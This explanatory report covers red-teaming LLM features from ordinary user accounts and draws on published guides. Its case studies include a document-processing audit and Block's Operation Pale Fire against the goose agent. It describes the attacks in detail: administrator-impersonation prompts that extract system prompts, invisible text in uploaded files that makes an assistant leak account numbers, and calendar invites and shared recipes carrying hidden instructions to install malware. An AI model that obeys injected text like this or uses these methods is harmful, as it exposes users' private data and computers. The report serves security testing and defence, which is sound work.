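# Testing AI products with internal red teams that hold ordinary user accounts

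## LLM features and attackers who already have an account

An LLM feature is a part of a software product that uses a large language model (LLM), a program that continues text based on patterns in its training data. The model reads a user's messages or the product's stored data, then answers or acts. Examples include an assistant that summarizes an inbox and a chat window that looks up an order and issues a refund. Some companies test these features with a red team, a group that has permission to attack a system as an adversary would so that its owner can fix what the group finds. In some of these tests, the team gets only ordinary user accounts, and its members act as malicious users. Reports on at least two such tests are public. One reason to test this way is that a product's permission system may cover little of the route a request takes through an LLM feature.

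### One request, from login to answer

A software company might sell an invoicing service to several thousand businesses. Each business is a tenant, a customer whose data must stay separate from other customers'. A clerk at one business could ask the service's assistant which invoices from a paper supplier are overdue, then tell it to email the list to her manager.

The account holder first logs in. Ordinary code checks her password, opens a session and attaches her name, tenant and role to it, just as software did twenty years ago.

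The application then builds the text the model will receive. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. These might limit the assistant to questions about invoices and forbid it to email anyone outside the clerk's company. The clerk's message comes next. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), the application simply joins the two strings.

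The next step is retrieval, a search that finds stored passages likely to help (here some invoices and a few emails from the supplier) and copies them into the context window, which is all the text the model can see when it produces an answer. Ordinary code runs the search and can restrict it to documents the clerk may open if the developers copied the original documents' permissions into the search index. *AI security testing*, a guide from the AI Exchange of the software-security community OWASP, counts a search that returns forbidden passages as a failure even if the model then declines to use them, because the data has already left the place where it was safe.

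The model often runs on another company's servers and has no list of who may see what. If another tenant's invoice reaches the context window, only the model's training and the wording of the system prompt can keep the model from quoting it to the clerk.

To send the email, the model produces a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out an action. That software is ordinary code and can run an authorization check to decide whether this clerk may send this data to this address. If the developers left out the check, the model's behavior is the only safeguard. The result of the call goes back into the context window, and the model continues. Finally, the application displays the answer, and code can still remove links from it or ask the clerk to confirm a step.

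A rule can be written in the system prompt or built into a tool. The model usually follows a system prompt that says "Email only colleagues", but a list of permitted addresses in the email tool enforces the rule whatever the model produces. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that controls which exist only in a system prompt are ineffective against an attacker who can influence the model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a human support agent who can grant refunds. The employer gives the person rules, expects that customers will sometimes mislead them, and has separate software cap the refunds.

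### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it to the model. For example, the invoicing assistant's system prompt might require formal English, and a user might type a message that makes the assistant ignore that rule and answer in rhyme. This harms nobody, but the user has overridden the developer's instruction.

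The injection is indirect if the text sits in data the model reads. Suppose the paper supplier adds a line at the foot of an invoice telling any assistant that summarizes the document to end with the word "pineapple". When the clerk asks for a summary, it ends with "pineapple", even though she typed nothing unusual and the supplier has no account on the service. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a more serious example, in which a job applicant hides text in a CV that tells the recruiter's screening tool to approve the application.

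His title refers to an older attack on SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For nearly thirty years, attackers have entered SQL commands into web forms that expected a name or an address. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database engine never treats the input as a command. An LLM has no such separation, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of one) from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. Developers can mark off untrusted passages, label them and add warnings, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates these as useful engineering practices that "do not create a hard security boundary".

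Two experiments suggest what happens instead. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) tasks with instructions that no single reply could satisfy. In one trial, five sources each demanded a different style of capital letters and underscores for the same field names, and the model followed the instruction in a tool's result over the developer's and the user's. In every model from Alibaba's Qwen family, a developer's instruction placed first lost most of its conflicts with later instructions. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models it won most of them, when the model acted at all. By the researchers' keyword count, at most 2.92% of the replies that settled a two-way conflict flagged it or hedged, so a user would rarely learn about the conflict. The conflicts were harmless and the models mostly small, so the percentages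 should not be applied to a product that runs on a leading commercial model. The difference between model families is more useful to a tester, because it means that changing the model can change which instruction wins.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how models internally represent the source of a piece of text. Developers mark each stretch of text with a role tag that identifies it as the user's message, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. The researchers wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a classifier on the model's internal activity, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the tags. When they applied it to a short conversation about gardening, style outweighed the tags. Passages in the style of the model's reasoning registered as reasoning at 85% on average with the correct tags, 83%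 with no tags, and 85% when the whole conversation was tagged as user text. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least role confusion to 70% where it measured the most.

Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's tests of its model Opus 5, no injection succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that on a test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. A company that builds on such a model starts from a much better position than one that uses a small open-weight model. Still, the browser result comes from Anthropic's own software, and a customer with an account can usually try more than 15 times. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to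 ever be fully 'solved'". OpenAI has also found that the most effective real attacks now resemble social engineering, and that filters which sort inputs into malicious and normal usually miss them. David C concludes that developers can reduce the likelihood and impact of an injection but should plan for some to succeed, and that an LLM may be the wrong component for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

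### Four attackers

An attacker with a valid account is anyone who logs in, legitimately or with a stolen login, and misuses the access the account gives.

A malicious customer signs up and uses their own account. On the invoicing service, this person might want another tenant's price list or a credit note they aren't entitled to.

A malicious employee uses the product at work with permissions that fit the job, but tries to get information the job doesn't require, such as a colleague's salary or the full client list a week before leaving for a competitor.

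A thief with a stolen login passes every authorization check that the account's owner would pass. The thief can therefore do harm by reading data the account is allowed to see, and a helpful assistant makes that data faster to find.

A privileged insider is a developer, administrator or operator with more access than an ordinary user. Depending on their role, they may be able to rewrite the system prompt, switch off a check or copy the database, and they don't need to manipulate a model to do it.

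Official terms don't match the categories in this list. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who "has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organization's resources". Insider threat is the chance that such a person will "use their authorized access or understanding of an organization to harm that organization", whether on purpose, through carelessness or by accident. The agency's examples include employees, contractors, vendors and the people who develop the organization's products. The malicious employee and the privileged insider both fit the definition. The examples don't include customers, and a thief who stole a password is an outsider. A company that reports an "insider threat test" could mean a test of almost any of these threats, so readers need to know which accounts the testers held.

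Testers with ordinary accounts imitate customers, employees and people using stolen accounts. They lack a privileged insider's access, so a test that finds no problems is not evidence about what an administrator could do.

One team can play all three parts because they look much alike from the server's side. Rex Booth, security chief of the identity-management company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* that when someone uses legitimate credentials, it is very hard to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. The three parts differ in goal and prior knowledge, and a written brief can set both. The same team can also stand in for the supplier in the pineapple example by planting text where another user's assistant will read it.

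CISA revised its guide to mitigating insider threats on September 9, 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new material covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive, but does not assess AI's role in insider incidents more broadly. A company will probably need other guidance on employees who use its own AI assistant to carry out an attack.

### What a login is worth

In older business software, an account gave a user access to a fixed set of screens. Each button ran code with one purpose, and a user who wanted to do more had to find a flaw in that code. An LLM feature accepts any sentence, and the account holder can keep writing until the session ends. This helps attackers. The OWASP AI Exchange cautions that a constraint that holds on the first turn of a conversation may fail by the tenth, and that resistance to single messages does not predict resistance over a session.

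Account holders can usually upload files too. An uploaded file may enter the store that retrieval searches, and its text may then appear in the context window of another user with more access than the person who wrote it.

The largest change is that the model may have wider access than the person talking to it. Suppose the invoicing company's developers, to save work, let the assistant read the database through one service account that can open every tenant's records. The clerk cannot open a competitor's invoices herself, but she can ask the assistant to open them. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program with broad privileges that someone with narrow privileges induces to use them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that an LLM is "inherently confusable", so the dependable remedy is to limit its privileges. He cites a rule of thumb from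 an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model handling information from some party should have no more privileges than that party.

OpenAI describes the same danger in terms of a source, meaning a way to influence the system, and a sink, meaning a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An attacker needs both, and on many products an ordinary account provides them, with the chat box and the upload button as sources and an email tool as the sink.

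### How the audit differs from other tests

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations that Microsoft's AI red team had conducted by October 2024. It quotes the security adage "real hackers don't break in, they log in" and reports that, similarly, simple hand-written attacks on AI systems often work as well as mathematically optimized ones, which typically require full access to the model. Testers who have only an ordinary account are therefore less limited than one might expect.

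In a penetration test, specialists search software and networks for exploitable flaws, such as an outdated library or a server that answers requests it should refuse. The Japan AI Safety Institute treats AI red teaming as an extension of this work, and the two overlap a good deal. An audit from ordinary accounts is narrower than a penetration test because its testers do only what an account holder could, but it also covers attempts to get the model to misbehave through prompts. In one of the Microsoft operations, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted an instruction that led the model to write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A search for software flaws alone would probably have missed that the model could be prompted into revealing the function names, and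 a test of the model alone would have missed that the script could extract user data.

A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts that evaluators put to many models to compare them. Bullwinkel and colleagues see it as a complement to red teaming, which takes far more human effort but can look for risks particular to one product. NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming* notes that a low score on a security benchmark reveals weaknesses, but a perfect score doesn't show that a model is secure, since its developer may have trained or patched it against those prompts. Even a secure model would not show that the invoicing service is secure, because no general benchmark has tested the service's search index and email tool.

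Tests for harmful content check whether a model will produce, for instance, hate speech or instructions for a crime. Microsoft's team runs these tests as well as security tests but classes the results separately, as safety impacts. NVIDIA also separates the two, on the grounds that security findings need reviewers with a security background, while content findings need ethicists, lawyers or other experts in the subject. An audit from ordinary accounts mainly checks whether someone can obtain data or trigger an action beyond what the account allows. If an assistant can be goaded into insulting a customer, that is a fault, but it belongs in a content test.

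Bullwinkel and colleagues describe every attack under the same five headings. The table applies these headings to an illustrative example and a real case, both from their paper.

| Heading | Meaning | Email assistant (illustration) | Video-processing application (real case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | The whole model or application under test | An assistant that summarizes a user's emails | An AI service that accepts uploaded video |
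| Actor | The person the testers imitate, who may be malicious or harmless | A scammer | A malicious user |
| Tactics, techniques and procedures | The stages of the attack, the methods, and the steps needed to reproduce it | An email with hidden text that leads the assistant to output a malicious link | A scan of the application's services, then the upload of a crafted file |
| Weakness | The flaw that makes the attack possible | The model often fails to separate the developer's instructions from the user's data | An outdated media component lets a file make the server send requests to internal addresses |
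| Impact | The harm that follows | Stolen data or malware, if the user clicks | Access to internal resources and higher privileges |

The owner's options depend largely on the entry in the weakness row. In the video case, the service's developers updated the component and cut it off from the network. The email case has no equivalent fix. The Microsoft team judges that filtering the input and training the model to rank its instructions both lower the risk, but that developers must still assume a model given private information may output it.

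## Two internal exercises, from inside and from outside

*The LLM Security Audit Nobody Wants to Do*, by Pranav Kulkarni, is one of the few detailed public descriptions of an audit run from ordinary user accounts. Kulkarni, the manager who ordered the audit, describes taking three engineers off feature work for two weeks and asking them to break their own product. The post is undated but was online by March 2026, and Kulkarni places the audit "last October", so it probably took place in October 2025.

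The product processes documents for financial firms. It had been on the market for about six months, and it used LLMs to summarize documents, pull out key facts and answer questions in a chat window. Customers uploaded loan applications, income statements and identity papers. The infrastructure and login system had already been through security tests, so Kulkarni limited the audit to the LLM features. He thought other security reviews were likely to miss these, because a penetration-testing firm knows how to look for SQL injection but probably not prompt injection, and the auditors who certify a company's security practices check access controls and encryption. He persuaded the product managers, who had a backlog and revenue targets, by arguing that a leak of customers' personal data would be an "existential problem".

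The team was a senior engineer who had built most of the LLM integration, a mid-level engineer with a background in security, and a junior engineer whom Kulkarni picked for her creativity and her willingness to break things. Their brief was to act as malicious users with valid accounts and find every way to make the model do something it shouldn't. They worked in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system filled with synthetic data, which are invented records with the structure and apparent sensitivity of real ones. Nobody had administrator rights, and two of the three could not see the source code. The third had written much of it, so the team knew more about the system than an ordinary customer would, even though it had the same access.

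### What the testers found

The testers began by asking for the system prompt in the chat window. The product rejected messages that contained certain obvious phrases, but the team got past this filter within an hour. Because the filter matched wording, a disguised request could get through, and the model could still understand and act on it. The most effective approach was to pose as an administrator running a diagnostic. The model couldn't reliably tell that the claim of authority came from a customer. About four of the seven variants exposed the system prompt. Two led the model to act outside the limits its developers had set, though Kulkarni doesn't say whether these two were among the four.

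For the indirect attack, the testers wrote a plausible financial report and added text, invisible to a human reader, instructing the assistant to include names and account numbers from other documents in the session when it summarized the report. The assistant did so roughly 40% of the time. The testers also tried other hiding places in the file. Kulkarni reports "meaningful success rates" for those but gives no figures.

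Retrieval leaked personal data even without any planted text. The search returned chunks of documents, and sometimes a neighboring chunk entered the context window with the relevant one. If a user asked for the interest rate on a loan, the neighboring chunk could contain the borrower's Social Security number, and a broad follow-up question about the surrounding text could lead the model to reveal it. In about 15% of test cases, the testers obtained personal data they had not specifically requested.

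The model could also make tool calls to generate summary reports, tag documents and send notification emails. The testers worded their requests carefully and got it to produce reports on documents that belonged to other users. Ordinary code checked whether a user who called the report service directly was allowed to open the document, but the application passed the model's output straight to the service without running this check.

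| Flaw | Change | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typed requests expose the system prompt | A classifier screens users' messages before the main model receives them, and a filter looks for signs of the system prompt in the answers. The old phrase filter stays as a minor defense. | 80 to 120 milliseconds per request |
| Hidden instructions in uploaded files | Code strips metadata and evens out formatting, a classifier looks for injections, and documents from different upload sessions never share a context window. | None given |
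| Unrequested personal data in answers | Code scans each answer for patterns such as government ID and account numbers, then blocks the answer and has the model write another. The developers also redrew the chunk boundaries. | None given |
| Reports on other users' documents | Every tool call goes through the same authorization check as a direct request. | None given, though an earlier fix would have been cheaper |
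| Old flaws that return after a change | Automated tests run with the rest of the product's checks, and a classifier examines a sample of live answers. | About 12 minutes per run |

These changes differ in how reliable they are. The authorization check and the separation of context windows are ordinary code, and they work whatever the model produces. They can still restrict the product, since a user may no longer be able to ask one question across documents from different uploads. The classifiers and the output scan only make a successful attack less likely. The scan leaves the Social Security number in the context window and tries to catch it in the output. It also depends on recognizable formats, which a borrower's medical history doesn't have. Kulkarni claims only a reasonable defense against the attacks he knows about, and he isn't confident that it will hold against the next generation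 of attacks.

He would do three things differently. He would start before launch, because other code had already been built around the missing authorization check, which made it harder to fix. He would set aside a few weeks of engineering time for fixes, which his team hadn't done, so it had to repair critical flaws while trying to deliver promised features. He would also keep more rigorous records, because customers later asked about the security of the LLM features and the written audit helped sales.

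Audits like this one can become routine. Kulkarni, in *Red-Teaming Our Own AI*, describes four engineers who spend one week each quarter attacking a document-processing system. They found that the safety filters, which the developers had tested almost entirely in English, caught perhaps 80% of the same attack patterns in Hindi and about 60% in Marathi. The repair took two development cycles because the team rebuilt the filters to compare meanings instead of words. One engineer also shifted the model's behavior over 15 to 20 harmless-looking messages, until it complied with requests it would have refused at the start. The existing checks examined each message alone, so the team added one that rereads the whole conversation every few turns and takes roughly 200 milliseconds each time.

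### Which findings crossed a permission boundary

A permission boundary separates what an account may see or do from what it may not. The tool-call flaw let one user cross it by obtaining a report on another user's document. The assistant was a confused deputy, as in the invoicing example, but here a working authorization check already existed and the developers had left it off one route.

The severity of the flaw depends on two details that Kulkarni omits. The first is whether the other users worked for a different customer. If they did, the flaw also broke the separation between tenants. The second is the form of the document identifiers, since the testers had to name documents they could not see. Any customer could guess identifiers that were numbered in sequence, but if they were long and random, an attacker would first have needed to learn one some other way.

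Kulkarni suspects that this flaw is extremely common, though he gives no count. Google Cloud describes a related case from its Mandiant security team. The testers altered a chat history that the application trusted, and the model treated the forged messages as genuine, which let the testers make unauthorized changes to accounts. In both cases, the application relied on the model's response to text instead of verifying what the user was allowed to do.

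The product kept each user's sessions apart, so the hidden instruction could draw only on documents belonging to the person who had asked for the summary. A customer who plants such an instruction in her own file learns nothing she couldn't learn by opening her other files.

The danger arises when someone other than the user wrote the uploaded file. A loan applicant could hide an instruction to the assistant in an income statement, which a bank employee could then upload along with other applicants' papers. The assistant might follow the instruction and put another applicant's account number in its summary. If the employee pasted the summary into a reply to the first applicant, the number would leave the bank even though every authorization check had worked. An instruction that changed the applicant's income in the summary would do harm without revealing anything.

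Data can also leave without the employee's help. If an application displays links or images from a model's answer, one of them can carry private data to an outside server. The weakness has been public since 2023, and NVIDIA reports that its red team still finds it in LLM applications. Data might also have leaked through the notification emails in Kulkarni's product, but he doesn't mention a test that combined them with a hidden instruction.

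The Social Security number was also in a document that the user could already open. Microsoft had a similar fault in early 2026, when its Copilot Chat assistant summarized emails from users' Sent and Drafts folders despite confidentiality labels meant to prevent this. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* (2026) dates the discovery to January 21 and the fix to February. In a statement quoted in Neowin's *Microsoft is uploading your confidential emails to Copilot for summarization*, the company said that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see", but conceded that the assistant should have excluded the emails.

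Leaks of this kind do harm when an answer reaches people who would not have seen the source document. A loan officer who asks about an interest rate may forward the reply to a broker, or read it on a shared screen. Permissions can also be too coarse for the job. A product that grants access only to whole files cannot let a clerk see the terms of a loan without also giving access to the borrower's identity number, so a malicious employee could ask for the number.

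Kulkarni says the personal data led to the most urgent repairs, although it was the tool-call flaw that let users see information they had no right to see. His priority is defensible if honest users were coming across Social Security numbers, since someone had to look for the tool-call flaw to find it. It would be hard to defend if that flaw let customers reach each other's loan files.

Unlike a customer's record, the system prompt is the developer's own text. OWASP's *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage* advises developers not to treat it as a secret. Even without the exact wording, an attacker can infer many of its rules by using the product and watching how it responds. The damage from a leak depends on what the developers put in the prompt. A leaked password gives the attacker access to whatever it protects. The prompt in one of Kulkarni's systems contained the criteria for flagging a document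 as high risk, so a fraudster who extracted it could have written a document that avoided them. His engineers moved the sensitive logic into application code, where a leaked prompt would not reveal it.

### The limits of one manager's account

Outsiders can't check these findings because Kulkarni names neither the product nor the model behind it. The product may not even belong to Velotio, the software company where he is director of engineering, since his profile lists 14 other companies whose engineering teams he has worked with. He also has reasons to present the audit favorably, because as a manager he had to justify two weeks of three people's time, and he later found the audit useful in sales. But he volunteers many unflattering details, including an authorization check that his own team forgot.

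The percentages are less certain than they look because the audit post doesn't say how many attempts the team made. Its only denominator is the seven direct variants, which are kinds of attack, and the team may have tried each one once or fifty times. "Roughly 40%" could mean two successes in five tries or 80 in 200, and the smaller sample would leave much more uncertainty. The 15% is also unclear because a "test case" might be a single question or a whole conversation. This vagueness matters least for the tool-call finding, because a single unauthorized report is enough to prove that a check is missing.

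Kulkarni's two posts are also hard to reconcile. The audit had three testers and began six months after launch. The companion post traces the quarterly practice to an engineer who got a system to output fabricated compliance data three months after launch. It describes a "first" cycle in which three of four engineers extracted the system prompt within an hour. The posts may concern different products, or he may have simplified the history, so their results can't safely be combined as if they came from one series of tests.

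### Operation Pale Fire

Kulkarni's testers started with a login, but the payments company Block wanted to know what an attacker without one could do. *How We Red-Teamed Our Own AI Agent* (Peedikayil and Ring, 2026), which Block published on January 15, 2026, describes Operation Pale Fire, in which Block's offensive security team played an outsider trying to compromise employees through goose. Goose is an agent, a program in which a model works through a task by making a series of tool calls. Block developed it and released it as open source. It can run commands on the user's computer and connect to services such as calendars through extensions.

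*Red Teaming an Internal AI Agent Through Prompt Injection and Social Engineering*, ZenML's third-party summary of a talk about the operation, gives more detail. ZenML dates the work to fall 2024, before goose became public, but this may be wrong, because Block's own post places it after the release and one of the models in ZenML's summary, Claude Sonnet 3.7, came out only in February 2025. Either way, the models are now old, so the team's difficulties with them are a poor guide to what current models would resist.

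The team first looked for an extension that would bring an outsider's text into goose's context window, and chose the one for Google Calendar. People outside the company could place events on employees' calendars without sending the usual email. The testers put an instruction in the event description and hid it from anyone reading the invitation. When an employee asked goose about the day's meetings, goose would read the event, and the instruction was meant to make it download and run a program. That program imitated an infostealer, a common type of malware that collects passwords and other data. Block's threat-intelligence staff had advised on what real infostealers do, because the exercise also tested the company's defenders.

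The team sent about 50 invitations a day, the most that Google would allow. They had not hit this limit in testing, because it doesn't apply to invitations within an organization. After about five days, no employee's computer had contacted the team's server.

Peedikayil and Ring give several reasons. Employees could choose among many models, and an instruction that worked on one might fail on another. The same model could behave differently from one run to the next. The calendar extension received a major update during the campaign, after which it often fetched the wrong dates and missed the planted event. ZenML adds that the testers had practiced on calendars with two or three events, while employees typically had eight to ten, so the planted text made up a smaller share of what the model read.

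For the second campaign, the team switched to recipes, which are files that package instructions and settings so colleagues can share a workflow. A recipe's text went into goose's system prompt, where it had more influence than a calendar entry, and goose loaded it without clearly showing the user what it contained. The testers sent invitations to a video meeting with a link to a poisoned recipe. When some employees joined, the testers presented slides as if at an internal training session and walked them through running the recipe. Requests reached the testers' server, but the malware never ran because the hidden instruction contained a typo. According to ZenML, nobody had noticed the typo because goose had silently corrected it during rehearsals.

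The team corrected the error and kept sending daily invitations, but it aimed its third campaign at goose's developers. It contacted them through public channels and reported a bug in how recipes displayed Arabic. A tester who knew right-to-left text well made the report convincing. An employee opened the recipe to investigate, and the malware ran on the employee's laptop.

ZenML reports that the malware's suspicious behavior on the laptop soon set off alerts, and that Block's defenders then contacted the red team through the company's procedure for telling exercises from real attacks. They isolated the laptop and traced the events back to the agent's prompt. The alerts came after the injection had already succeeded. In a later joint exercise, the two teams found that the concealed text appeared as odd characters in the logs, which gave the defenders an earlier sign to look for.

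Block changed its calendar settings so that invitations from unknown outsiders appear only after the employee acknowledges them. Goose's developers made recipes show their instructions and removed the kind of invisible text the testers had used. They also began work on detecting injections. As of May 2026, goose's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes warnings before a new or changed recipe runs and an optional scan of tool calls, which it calls "a safeguard, not a guarantee". If the user approves a flagged command, it still runs with all of the user's permissions.

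### What each team could observe

In Kulkarni's staging environment, the testers could read every answer, so when an attack failed they could change the wording and try again. This is how they arrived at figures such as 40%. Block's team could only watch a server and wait. When it received nothing for five days, the model might have ignored the instruction, the extension might never have fetched the event, or no employee might have asked about the calendar that morning. Someone who saw only that first campaign might have concluded that goose resisted injection, but the campaign failed partly because of a faulty extension.

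On the other hand, Block's team met conditions that a staging environment easily leaves out. The crowded calendars are the clearest example, and Kulkarni's figures may also depend on how crowded the session was. The model read his poisoned report alongside whatever synthetic documents the testers had put there. If real customers keep many more documents open, the hidden line might get less of the model's attention and work less than 40% of the time, though there would also be more for it to expose.

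Block also learned whether anyone would notice the attack. Kulkarni describes no defenders in his exercise, so it can't show whether the company would have spotted a customer requesting reports on other people's documents. Such a customer runs no malware and triggers no alert on a laptop. The only trace might be a series of report requests that each look valid.

A staging environment also contained no employees for the testers to deceive. Block's attack succeeded because a developer tried to help with a bug report, and the testers could not have discovered that weakness by typing prompts into goose. However, the red team was only partly in an outsider's position, because it knew which extensions its colleagues used. A real outsider would have had to find out or guess.

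Pale Fire was unlikely to find a flaw like the missing authorization check in Kulkarni's product. Goose runs with the permissions of the employee who starts it, and the team was trying to get a program onto that employee's computer. Even if every invitation had worked, the operation would not have shown whether one user could read another's files. To find that out, someone has to log in and try the tools one at a time. ZenML reports that Block also audited the extensions on its internal marketplace and found one for Google Docs that could share documents with people outside the company. An employee with an ordinary copy of goose could have found this problem without deceiving anyone.

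## Setting the scope and writing the brief

Kulkarni reports his team's brief in one sentence, which told the testers to act as malicious users and make the model misbehave. This was enough to find a missing authorization check. But the sentence doesn't specify tenants, roles or what the model shouldn't do, and readers of his post still can't tell whether one customer could reach another's files. A fuller brief would have listed the tenants, roles and prohibited behavior before testing began.

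### Planning steps in two guides

The Japan AI Safety Institute divides red teaming into 15 steps. In the first five, managers approve the exercise and find the money and people, and the red team then writes a plan, prepares the test environment and confirms whom to call if something breaks. In steps 6 to 10, the team identifies what could go wrong, plans how an attacker would cause it, runs the attacks, keeps records, and asks the system's owners to close its temporary accounts. The last five steps cover reporting, repairs and follow-up. Most scope decisions come in step 3, but the team doesn't list the information it has to protect until step 6. It is easier to make that list earlier, because the choice of components and limits depends on what the company most wants to protect.

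OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on October 20, divides red teaming into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, described the phases in July, when a draft was open for public comment. During planning, the team sets objectives, assembles people with the right skills and agrees on rules. During reconnaissance, it gathers information about the product, for example by inferring the model's family from how it refuses unsafe requests. It then maps every point where someone could reach or influence the system, and turns the map into a test plan.

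In both guides, the team plans individual attacks after it has fixed the scope, so the brief itself can be short.

### The attacker and the account

Google's AI red team begins an exercise by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, and only then works out the steps (Fabian and Rosenblatt, 2026, *How Google Does It*). In an audit from ordinary accounts, the account largely determines what the attacker can do. A malicious employee and a thief with that employee's login would have the same account, so the brief also has to give each attacker a goal and some starting knowledge. A description such as "a sales employee who wants to know what the managers earn" is specific enough.

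Red team accounts should usually have the least privileged role that many people hold. An administrator's account hides permission faults, because an administrator is allowed to see almost everything the assistant could reveal. Adding a very narrow role, such as a contractor with access to one folder, is useful because that user isn't allowed to see most of what the assistant can reach.

Testers also need an account on the other side of each boundary. To show that one tenant can read another's records, they need a second tenant whose records they know. Otherwise they might miss a leak or have to use a real customer's data. They can fill the second tenant with canary records, which are invented documents that each contain a unique value. If one of these values appears in an answer to the first tenant, that proves a leak. With two accounts that have the same role in the same tenant, testers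 can check whether colleagues' private files and conversations stay separate.

Testers should create their accounts through the normal sign-up process. An engineer's account may have hidden settings that no customer has, such as early access to features or an exemption from usage limits, and the results would then not reflect a customer's account. The Japan AI Safety Institute suggests that the red team request access rights, logs and API keys (credentials that let a program call a service) where it needs them. Logs help testers see what happened, but an attack that relies on a key customers can't get doesn't show what a customer could do.

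The attackers in the plan are candidates, and the institute chooses one for each attack scenario later.

### What counts as a loss

The Japan AI Safety Institute's method starts with a diagram of the system. The planner notes what information each component holds and marks what must be kept from attackers, then explains to colleagues which attacks might work. Data scientists and security staff judge how feasible each attack is and how far the damage could spread. The product's managers and risk staff describe what that damage would mean for the business, such as lost sales or a lawsuit. The team keeps the scenarios that are likely to succeed or would do the most harm.

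The institute wants these scenarios to cover seven topics, including toxic output, misinformation and fairness. An audit from ordinary accounts mainly concerns two of them, privacy and security. The brief should state that the audit leaves out the other five, or a manager may assume somebody tested them.

An AI product can cause harm through its actions as well as by leaking data. *The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OWASP's 2026 list of LLM risks moved "excessive agency" from sixth place to third. This means a model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires. An assistant that never reveals a secret could still share a folder with the wrong person, delete a contract or approve an invoice.

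Each loss should be an event that someone can check. People are less likely to disagree about whether the contractor's account displayed text from the personnel folder than about whether "the model reveals confidential information".

Prompt injection needs finer distinctions because an attack can partly succeed. OWASP's *AI Red Teaming* counts an injection as successful when the model acts on the injected instructions, but also considers how far a partial attempt got and what it made possible. The Japanese guide separates whether hostile input gets past the filters to the model, whether the model then produces harmful output, and whether that output gets past later checks and does damage. In one of its examples, an assistant searches an organization's internal database. Testers first check whether the database holds more confidential information about members than it needs to. They then pose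 as a member and try to get the model to disclose some of that information. Finally, they check whether the disclosure gets past the output filter.

A brief can count only disclosure to the attacker as a loss and ask testers to record other failures as weaknesses. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends fixing these weaknesses too, since a leak that does no direct harm may help someone build a better attack. One such weakness is a search that passes forbidden text to the model without the user seeing it. Testers can detect this only if they, or someone helping them, can read the search logs.

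The people responsible for the data should supply the list of what is permitted. If developers copy the list from the current settings, a folder mistakenly left open to everyone will count as permitted. An assistant makes such mistakes easier to exploit, because a salary file that has sat unnoticed for years in a folder nobody browses might turn up as soon as someone asks about pay. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), the predecessor of the manual, notes that the exploits of Microsoft's Copilot shown at the 2024 Black Hat conference mostly relied on weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model.

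The brief also has to specify whether unrequested data counts as a finding when the user could have opened the document anyway. A strict definition of a permission breach would have excluded the Social Security numbers that Kulkarni's team found.

The audit needs a measure of success. OWASP suggests the number and severity of vulnerabilities, but says the real measure is whether the team effectively tested the use cases and attack scenarios it set out to test. The latter is the better standard because a target for the number of findings encourages testers to report trivial ones and makes an audit of a well-built product look like a failure.

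### Which components are in scope

The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends testing the whole system and sorting its parts into commercial services, open-source software and software the company wrote. Testers can examine the internals of open-source software and the company's own code, but with a commercial service they can usually only send input and observe the output. They may not learn what filters the provider has installed, and they can hardly check the training data for personal information if they don't know what it was.

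The model is often a service rented from another company. The UK government's guidance for public services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing* (2024), requires a team to get a supplier's explicit consent before reviewing the supplier's software as part of a test. Fabian and Rosenblatt report that Google limits its exercises to systems that its parent company fully owns and manages. A smaller company that copied this rule would have to exclude the model it rents, even though every prompt its testers type goes to that model.

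A workable compromise is to attack the company's own application and observe how the rented model responds within it. Attempts to break into the provider's servers, copy its model or exhaust its capacity stay out of scope. Someone should first check whether the provider's terms permit hostile prompts, how many requests they allow and which logs the provider will share. The Japanese guide rules out flooding commercial services with requests or sending them single requests that take an unusual amount of computing. A separate API key for the tests is a sensible precaution, because the live product would go down if it shared a key that the provider suspended over hostile traffic.

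The assistant's tools may reach systems that belong to other departments, such as the mail server or the accounting database. The owners of those systems need to know the test dates and the likely effects. A product that learns from its users needs extra care, because hostile messages could change how the product behaves later. The institute advises agreeing before the test on how far the team can restore the system to its original state.

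OWASP also recommends listing what the scope excludes. If the mobile app is on that list, nobody will mistake a lack of findings about it for a good result.

### What the testers know

A test is black-box if the testers start with no inside knowledge of the system, white-box if they know its design well, and gray-box if they know part of it. Even a black-box tester with an account can read the help pages and see the menus and error messages.

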